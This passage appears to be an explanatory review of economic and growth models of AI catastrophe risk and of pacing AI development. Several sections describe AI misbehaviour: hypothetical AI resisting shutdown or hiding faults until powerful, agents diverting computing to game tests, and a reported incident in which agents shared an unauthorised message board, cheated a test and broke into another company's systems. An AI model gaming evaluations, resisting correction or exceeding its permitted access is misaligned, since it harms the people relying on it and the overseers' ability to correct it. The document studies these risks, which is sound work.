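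The company loses a new model's help with its research for about six weeks. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the new model would have made research 6% faster. Doing without it for 42 days then delays later milestones by 42 − 42/1.06 days, or a little over two days, which is close to Lifland's figure. If the new model would have made research 50% faster, the same calculation gives a delay of two weeks. The same pause could therefore delay milestones much more once each new model speeds up research by a larger amount.

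This reasoning assumes that capability grows smoothly. If a danger appeared only with the next pretrained model, and no other company reached it first, it would arrive the full six weeks later.

The AI Futures Project estimates larger effects for measures that apply to every model or that limit research itself. One such measure is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for capability research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days.

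| Measure | Median or rough estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Capability research limited to 15% of computing from January 2027 | about a year |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule holds back every generation of models, and each late model delays the next. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only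 slightly worse.

### What the estimate doesn't count

The two or three days measure only the delay to capability, which is half of the gap between capability and safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and other safety projects. This could both slow capability research and speed up safety research.

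In Gan's baseline, 5% of computing goes to safety and the risk from later models halves about every eight months. Two or three extra days at that rate would reduce the risk by less than 1%. But if a laboratory doubled the safety share to 10% for six weeks, safety research would go about a fifth faster and gain nearly nine days of ordinary progress. Raising the safety share during a delay could thus matter about three times as much as the delay itself, and more if the extra effort continues afterwards.

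These numbers are very uncertain. Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, and chose a value to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a careful regime could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. If the true productivity were half as high, each halving would take 16 months. Gan's equation also leaves out the people Anthropic moved, because it counts only computing.

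The estimate also leaves out the value of better security. A thief who stole the model's weights would avoid most of the cost of developing it, so a laboratory that slows down while its weights are easy to steal may just help a less careful rival catch up.

Other companies' responses to a slowdown could do more good than the slowdown itself, or could cancel out its benefits. Amodei hopes responsible practices will spread, and says rivals often adopt a practice once job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front also encourages others to race. A commenter in StanislavKrym's forum thread *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, rivals have less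 reason to see the delay as a sacrifice worth matching.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much safety researchers could achieve in a year, so a better forecast of capability would not settle the dispute. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

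### Making capability wait for safety

The Next Web reported that, on the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for common limits like those Pachocki suggests, which laboratories could pass only with adequate safeguards. In the equations, A would stop at each limit until S caught up, so the gap could grow no wider than the distance between limits, however fast research became.

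They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, which expresses pretraining loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a minimum.

One objection to such a measure is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that it is also easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A could then appear to stand still under the rule while the real gap widened. The AI Futures Project prefers a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests, although companies might train their models to do deliberately badly on those.

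The rule also needs a measure of S. Westover (2026) says in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Without an agreed standard, auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to let work continue, and Westover expects the auditors would often approve dangerous models.

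## How do models that include catastrophe treat it?

Economists who put disaster into a growth model usually use a hazard rate, the probability per year that catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. A steady hazard of 1% a year gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years and 33% over forty. The modeller also has to decide what the hazard depends on, such as how advanced technology is, how much people use it, how fast it changes or how much people spend on safety. These choices lead to opposite advice about slowing down.

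### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. In each year of use, consumption grows at a rate g, say 10%, and the AI carries a hazard H of killing everyone. The total risk therefore depends only on how long people use the AI. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

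The society should keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/H

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v starts at about 6. If g is 10% and H is 1%, g/H is 10, and the AI is worth using. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption, so v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

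How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar only a quarter as much, and well-being has an upper limit.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
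|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If H is 2% instead of 1%, g/H falls to 5, which is below 6. The society should then never use the AI, whatever the value of γ.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk that a planner who cares about everyone's well-being should accept.

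| What AI delivers if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When well-being has an upper limit, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk. Longer lives can justify more, because they add years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

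Giving more weight to future generations makes the planner more cautious if AI only raises consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight can make the planner less cautious, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk is above 90%. This happens because future people would live longer too, and the planner adds up all their years of life. Many people would reject this way of counting, and Jones presents the result as a surprise.

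Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. A forum essay on his paper, *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds a pause for safety work to his simple model. It also lets the economy grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

### How much should a society spend on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI anyway and lets them pay to make it safer. The risk is again a single event, but now it falls as safety spending rises. The main example makes these assumptions:

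- Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An American life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is so high because avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, and American GDP per person is only about $85,000. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

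Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varied assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In another 33%, it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

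Faster AI progress matters here mainly because it leaves less time to spend on safety. If the danger comes after five years instead of ten, optimal spending rises only slightly, to 16.9% of GDP a year, so total spending is little more than half as large. The remaining risk is 0.78%. Jones assumes that a given sum buys the same safety whether it is spent over five years or ten. That is optimistic if safety researchers duplicate one another's work when many work at once, as in the previous section's equation.

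### Can faster growth be safer?

In Jones's models, a society that never uses AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that is already dangerous, for example because of nuclear weapons. The risk of catastrophe in their model depends on the level of technology and on safety policy.

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, until further inventions make the world safe. If that stage lasts 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is 39%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 22%. If progress stops during the stage, catastrophe is certain eventually.

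The argument holds only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that advancing vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering viruses could reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. Their result therefore doesn't cover a takeoff in which AI capability grows faster than people's ability to understand and correct AI.

Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. In the fuller model, the hazard is

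H = kA^a x^b

where A is the level of technology, k is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety. The exponent b is larger than a, so people can always lower the hazard by keeping consumption where it was and putting all new output into safety. If γ is above 1, they eventually give up so much that the hazard falls towards zero. It rises at first and then declines, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

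In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that in its model, the hazard would stay the same if growth stopped for 1,000 years. The commenter expected it to fall nearly to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. According to a *Summary* of the argument, the philosopher David Thorstad made a related objection that the early model tied danger to consumption, while the worst risks plausibly come from the growth of technology.

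The 2024 paper models this possibility by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology and multiplies the yearly hazard there by 2^ζ, so total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The next table applies this to the 65% example, with safety policy at each level of technology unchanged.

| ζ | Chance of survival if progress is twice as fast | If progress is ten times as fast |
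|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 87% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 26% |
| 2 | 42% | 1% |

Speeding up lowers the risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a well-chosen policy response can shift this boundary, so that speeding up lowers the risk in a much wider range of cases. A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, the safest pace is finite, but it is never zero while existing technology poses any danger.

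Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could be well above 1 if companies and governments need a fixed amount of time to notice a problem and respond, because a faster takeoff would then allow a larger number of dangerous steps before each response.

Jones's advice would also change if the hazard depended on the speed of growth. Suppose the hazard H rises with the square of the growth rate g, so doubling growth to 20% raises the hazard from 1% a year to 4%. At that speed g/H is 5, and the society shouldn't use the AI at all. At 5% growth, the hazard is only 0.25% a year. With γ at 2, the society could get the same 57% gain in consumption in nine years instead of 4.5, with about half the total risk.

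### Waiting to learn how dangerous AI is

The models discussed so far assume that people know the hazard. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), society learns about it over time. In this model, the likelihood of a disaster depends on whether the technology is dangerous, and the damage depends on how widely people have adopted it. If they can't reverse the damage, delaying adoption to learn more can be worthwhile.

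Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that a technology is dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that probability starts at 50%, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster with a hazard of 5% a year. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 38% after ten years without a disaster and to 18% after thirty. Society can then use the technology in more and more sectors. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best path of adoption is gradual and typically speeds up over time.

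The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Firms adopt too quickly if they don't bear all the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector would help but usually wouldn't be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the economists favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

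This doesn't necessarily conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner, since a society could develop technology quickly and adopt it slowly. But AI laboratories use each model to help develop the next, so for them, slower adoption also means slower development.

### From abundance to extinction

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets out a tree of possible futures with four branching points. The first is whether AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If it does, the second is whether it takes over the main decisions. After a takeover, the third is whether its goals match human interests. If they match at first, the fourth is whether the AI accepts correction when circumstances change. Humans go extinct or are permanently disempowered if the AI's goals don't match their interests or if it refuses correction.

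If every branch has a 50% chance, the probability is about 19% for disaster and 6% for abundance. In the remaining 75% of cases, either the AI never arrives or people keep control of it, and there is no growth explosion. Growiec and Prettner assume that an explosion requires a takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow the economy down.

They then ask how much risk a planner should accept. In their main example, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. With these values, the planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%.

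This limit is far lower than Jones's, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. Their tables imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. They treat life as worth living at any consumption above roughly 1/47,000 of today's level, or about a dollar a year for someone who now consumes $47,000. With Jones's value of 6, the same equations give a limit of about 16%.

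Their estimates of what people would pay to avoid the risk are less sensitive. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%. But both figures assume that the payment removes the risk completely, and no one knows how to do that. Jones's spending model accounts for how effective spending is, which makes it a better guide to setting a budget.

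In another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the danger builds up gradually. The AI's goals no longer change, and it does nothing about the side effects of growth. The hazard is a constant k multiplied by the logarithm of consumption, so it rises for ever. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is

√(π/(2kg))

With k at 0.001, this is 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%. Faster growth shortens human survival here because it brings the higher hazards sooner and there is no safe stage to reach. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, faster growth improves the odds of survival because people buy more safety as they get richer, which makes a safe stage reachable.

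### What if AI affects the hazard itself?

In most of these models, people can limit the risk, but AI systems that resisted their developers could take away that ability. In Jones's first model, a society with γ at 2 plans to use the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk. If the AI then prevented people from switching it off and kept running for 40 years, the risk would be 33%.

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model relies on learning from years without a disaster. Those years would be much less informative if a dangerous AI behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop people from correcting it. In the invented example, if such an AI would wait at least thirty years before acting, the chance that the technology is dangerous would still be 50% after thirty years without a disaster.

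Safety spending could also become less effective. In Jones's spending model, suppose AI gets better at hiding its faults, so that spending a full year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%. The best level of spending then falls from 15.8% of GDP to 7.2%, and the remaining risk rises from 0.67% to 0.93%. A society that followed the model would spend less on safety because its AI was harder to make safe. That makes sense if spending is the only option, but a society that could also delay AI would have a stronger reason to do so.

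Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on b being larger than a. If more advanced AI were so good at defeating safety measures that a was at least as large as b, putting all new output into safety would no longer lower the hazard. In their model, catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

Growiec and Prettner come closest to including AI that resists people, because their tree has a branch for AI that refuses correction. But they give that branch a fixed probability, which doesn't rise as AI becomes more capable or progress gets faster.

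### Whose numbers, and whose risk?

One objection is that the modellers choose the risks themselves. Jones calls the 1% and 2% hazards in *The A.I. Dilemma* "completely made up", yet in that model a society with logarithmic utility should use AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. Even when a model is run millions of times, the result still depends on the range of risks chosen. Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP comes from drawing the risk of extinction evenly between 0% and 2%, and it rises to 20.7% when the range is 0% to 10%.

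The models also use one representative person, or a planner who adds up everyone's well-being, but people would disagree about the same gamble. By Jones's formula with γ at 2, an American who consumes half the average would want to use the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk, while someone who consumes twice the average wouldn't want to use it at all. Both results assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. A worker whose income didn't rise would have no reason to accept any risk, unless AI brought other benefits such as better medicine.

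Jones also notes that in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people would consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution.

In practice, a few political leaders and company heads may decide for everyone. They are mostly rich, so Jones's formula implies that they should be unusually cautious. Growiec and Prettner think these leaders' public behaviour suggests the opposite, and add that competition may push them to take the risk anyway.

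In reply to the first objection, Jones says he aims to study how the answer changes with the assumptions, and that the models can't settle whether to stop AI. They can still be used to check whether someone's choices fit their beliefs. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10% to 25%. In Jones's second model with γ at 2, no amount of extra consumption would justify a risk that high. Someone who accepts that risk needs another reason, such as expecting AI to greatly lengthen human lives, or believing that a less careful rival would build AI anyway.

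## What if AI workers pursue aims of their own?

Almost all the growth models covered so far assume that AI does the work people give it. Task-based models treat AI as a kind of capital, like a tractor, and research models count a million copies of an AI as a million loyal researchers. Ord suggests that the research equations describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. These equations include the amount of labour but have no variable for what the AI workers are trying to achieve.

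Human workers can be disloyal too, but they don't usually all share the same fault. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has an independent 1% chance of working against their employer. About ten of them will, and the other 990 can notice and stop them. With 1,000 copies of one AI model, a 1% chance that the model is disloyal could mean a 1% chance that every copy is. The expected number of disloyal workers is ten in both cases, but if the AI model is disloyal, there may be no loyal workers to stop the copies.

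### An agent that values two things

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements models an economy whose AI agents have aims of their own. A firm's owner gives an AI agent a stock of computing power, A (which stood for software efficiency in the earlier sections). The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test of its software without making the software do what the firm needs.

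The agent chooses b to make this sum as large as possible:

m(X) Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

- Π (capital pi) is the firm's profit, which depends on the computing left for useful work, A − b, and on wages and prices.
- X is the total computing that all the agents in the economy divert.
- m(X) is the share of income that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that becomes more likely as X rises.
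- The last term is the "proxy score", the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. ψ (psi) is how much weight the agent gives it, and b₀ sets how quickly the reward for further diversion falls.

The agent diverts computing until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score:

m(X) Πₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here Πₐ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful computing. If diverting even the first unit would lose more than it adds, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned aim without acting on it.

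Market prices restrain diversion because AI and human workers make each other more productive. When agents divert more computing, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, so agents have more to lose by diverting another unit. In Pinter's main example, halving useful computing raises Πₐ by 74%, compared with 59% if wages stayed the same.

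This restraint works only because the agent cares about profit, perhaps because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. If it valued only the proxy score, it would divert all its computing, whatever happened to wages. Pinter also assumes that owners can't enforce how their agents use the computing but do know what the agents value, which real owners may not.

### How the same agents can behave well or badly

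Diversion can harm other firms, for example by damaging systems they share. In the model, a disaster happens with probability

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ (xi) sets how dangerous diversion is. A disaster destroys part of the economy's output. Each agent is too small to affect this risk noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution.

The disaster reduces profits but not the proxy score, because an agent that has passed a test keeps the credit. If agents expect others to divert a lot, they expect less profit from useful work, and diversion becomes more attractive. Their expectation can then make itself come true. In Pinter's main example, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, identical agents can settle into either of these outcomes:

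| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |
| Expected income left for people, on the same scale | 86% | 1.5% |

There is also a solution at about 35%, but it is unstable, and small changes in what agents expect lead away from it.

A gradual change in the agents' aims can therefore have a sudden effect. If ψ rises slowly from the table's value of 0.023, diversion in the better outcome grows to about 16%. Once ψ passes 0.0272, that outcome no longer exists, and diversion jumps to about 90%. A regulator who watched only the early part would see a modest problem getting slightly worse.

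The jump depends on assuming that a disaster leaves the score intact. If a disaster reduced the score and profits by the same proportion, expecting a disaster would not make diversion more attractive. An intact score is plausible for an agent rewarded only for passing today's test, but less so for one that needs a working economy to achieve its aims.

### Investment, checking and a single controller

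Firms in Pinter's one-sector model buy too much computing. Each owner takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. But when all of them expand, wages rise, agents divert more, and a disaster becomes more likely. In a numerical example, firms install 1 unit of computing when 0.86 would be best for people.

This result can reverse in an economy with two sectors. Suppose one makes software and the other makes devices that need it. More AI in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which can draw software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, a tax on computing makes people better off if it falls on one sector and worse off if it falls on the other. So the model doesn't support a general rule that firms invest too much in AI.

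Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. More verification reduces diversion, which raises useful output and wages. This makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes some of the gain, so extra spending on verification doesn't always make people better off. Moving a little money from computing to verification does, because it reduces diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

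Pinter also considers one system that directs the agents of many firms. This system has a reason to divert less because it is large enough to affect the risk of disaster. But its diversion also lowers wages, so workers bear part of the cost, and this gives it a reason to divert more. Either effect can be larger. By Pinter's equations, a system controlling every firm in the table's example would divert nothing. If disasters were much rarer and milder, it could divert about 45% of computing, while separate agents would divert 2%.

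Pinter got those milder conditions by asking four language models, three times each, about a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of computing, and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. With these values, only one outcome is possible, and the shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

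These figures are the AI models' opinions, not measurements. Most of the models stated directly how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk, so the low diversion is mainly an input to Pinter's calculation. The models are also the kind of system whose honesty is in question. Two of their more pessimistic scenarios put the chance of a common loss at about 68% and 83%. The exercise shows that the feedback from shared risk hardly matters if diversion and losses are both small. To find out whether they are, researchers would need data on how much computing power agents divert in real firms.

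### When selection shapes the aims

Pinter keeps the agents' aims fixed, but Ely and Szentes (2024) let them change in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. The machines in their model make goods for people and also make new machines, which run a copy of their maker's software. An efficient machine replaces itself once and spends the rest of its output on goods. A small copying error might create a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself instead. If nothing held such machines back, they could grow from one in a million to outnumber the efficient ones after about 1,400 generations.

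If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, the market can prevent this. Faulty machines sell for less, so firms give them less electricity, and they die out. Ely and Szentes prove that even the slightest imperfection in what buyers can see removes this protection. Firms still control the electricity, but they can't reliably tell which machines to unplug. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only more machines and people get nothing.

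Perfect transparency matters so much because, as an error gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks faster than the machine's advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that the advantage equals the size of the error and the penalty is 20 times the square of the error. An error of 10% then brings an advantage of 10% and a penalty of 20%, so it dies out. An error of 1% brings an advantage of 1% and a penalty of only 0.2%, so it spreads.

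The proof shows where the economy ends up but not how soon. 1,400 generations would take 700 years at six months per generation, but less than four years at one day per generation. The model also assumes that machines pass on their own software, whereas companies today decide which AI models to run.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned. In his simulation, 100 farms run by a language model grow hops or barley and have to trade to brew beer. Each farm decides how much beer to give to people and how much to use for expansion. It follows a short list of written principles, which the model revises after every round and new farms inherit. At the start, every farm's principles include giving people half of its beer, at least when its trading partner also shares. Farms that give away less can expand faster, so selection works against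 generosity.

| Other starting principles | Share of beer that people received over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| None about trade | 14% |
| Trade only with farms that share | 22% |
| Also refuse partners that aren't selective about their own partners | 27% |
| The same, but relax these rules when sharing becomes rare | 33% |

In the first three versions, people's share had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Refusing to trade with selfish farms delayed the decline but didn't stop it. Strict farms did badly once they were outnumbered, because they gave beer away and had few partners left. The flexible farms lasted longer because they gave less and traded more freely when sharing became rare. But this meant people got less from them just when selfish farms were taking over.

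Chassang made farms fail and change their principles unusually often to reduce the computation the simulation needed, so the simulation's timing is weak evidence about real AI. The farms can also read one another's principles, which would be hard to arrange between competing companies. If a few large producers dominated the economy, refusing to trade with them might be impossible.

*The Selfish Machine* raises the more basic objection that people choose which AI systems to keep, so they can select for obedience, much as farmers did with domestic animals. Even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish AI if customers want AI that is safe to use. But the paper accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

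However, people can select only for what they can see. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If deceiving those people gets a system more computing power than its ability alone would, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would help against flattery, but a system can cheat on an objective test too.

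### Flaws that survive in the research loop

Laboratories already use each AI model to help build the next, so a flaw could pass from one to another even if nobody, human or AI, intended it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained repeatedly on their own outputs could gradually become misaligned over several rounds, even though they started out aligned and the outputs they first learned from were safe. The experiments covered two families of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the cause is still unclear, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

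How long such a flaw lasts depends on how often people fix it. Suppose a sound model has a 2% chance of producing a flawed successor, and people have a 50% chance of repairing a flaw in each new generation. In the long run, about 4% of generations are flawed. If the flawed models also help to test their successors, and the chance of repair falls to 1%, two thirds of generations are flawed. These numbers are invented, but they show how important it is to be able to check a new model without relying on the old one.

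The chance of repair could fall for several reasons. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a system that improves itself may also change its own safeguards. A laboratory would then have to recheck every guarantee for each successor, and a fast takeoff would leave less time to do so.

The starting point can matter too. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies models that companies repeatedly retrain on outputs selected by the company and the public. It proves that, with a standard way of modelling these choices, the process can't simultaneously keep the outputs varied, give both groups equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point. More rounds of selection may therefore not correct an early mistake.

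### What teams of agents have done

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

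According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

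The agents put effort into a score instead of the intended work, as in Pinter's model, but they also recruited one another. Chassang quotes parts of their reasoning from the official reports. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but carried on, partly because others were doing it. Another refused because it considered the attack clearly unethical. So copies of a model don't always act alike, and what some do can influence the others. This influence is more direct than in Pinter's model, where agents affect one another only through prices and shared risk.

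The incident also shows that a flaw can spread without new training. One agent left notes with a mistaken idea of how the test was scored, and a later agent accepted it. Chassang compares this to how ideas spread among people.

The investigators had limited time, and OpenAI removed some information from their report. The investigators say none of it was important to their conclusions, except where noted. A commenter in the forum discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticises OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

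Teams of agents can also be unsafe even when no agent has a bad aim. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compare teams with single agents on software and consulting work. They trace much of the difference in safety to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting agents talk in a group or criticise one another's work didn't reliably make teams safer, but putting one agent in charge of safety did.

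Google reported in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This counts against the idea that every capable model will undermine its monitors. In rare cases during training, the model did try to game its grading, but a system can cheat for a better score without aiming to escape supervision. The tests are weaker evidence about a model that can recognise a test, and tests of single agents may miss problems that appear only in teams.

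### Takeoff speed or human control?

Agents that divert a fixed share of their effort would slow takeoff but not stop the acceleration, just as a fixed alignment overhead does. In the earlier illustration, the thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take 2.8 years instead of 2.7 if AI researchers diverted 6% of their effort, which is near the top of the language models' estimates. If they diverted 87%, as in Pinter's worse outcome, it would take a little over nine years. But diversion could speed up takeoff if agents used the diverted computing power to improve themselves.

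The effect on human control could be much larger. If a laboratory had 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, 6% of their effort would equal the work of 1.2 million, or 1.2 billion after a thousandfold gain in efficiency. If all of this effort went into gaming tests, most of it would be wasted, but a much smaller amount could do lasting harm if it went into weakening monitoring or passing flaws to the next model.

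Agents could also do some assigned work well and some badly. Suppose they put full effort into capability research but only half effort into safety research. With the parameters used earlier for safety research, safety progress would be about a third slower, while capabilities would advance on schedule. A company that measured only how quickly its models improved would not notice the slowdown.

An obvious incident like the attack on Hugging Face might lead companies or governments to slow AI research, which could delay takeoff far more than the diverted computing does. Unnoticed misbehaviour wouldn't cause this delay, so people could lose control during a takeoff that looks normal in every growth statistic.

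## Who stays in control when people are no longer needed for production?

Most growth models can't show people losing control of the economy, because they assume from the start that people own it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) represent everyone as a single household that does all the work, owns all the machines and receives all the income. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. If wages collapse in this model, the household receives the lost income as a return on its machines, so it stays in charge of the economy however little its work is worth.

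Most real households live mainly on wages, though, so it matters when wages would rise and when they would fall.

### The race between automation and investment

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do a share Φ (capital phi) of all tasks, and only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. Automation affects wages in two ways. It gives plentiful machines work that scarce people used to do, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, so each extra worker adds less. Workers earn more than machines only while

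K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. In other words, there must be more machines for each automated task than workers for each human one.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to an economy with σ = 0.5 and ten machines per worker. In this economy, a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
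|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

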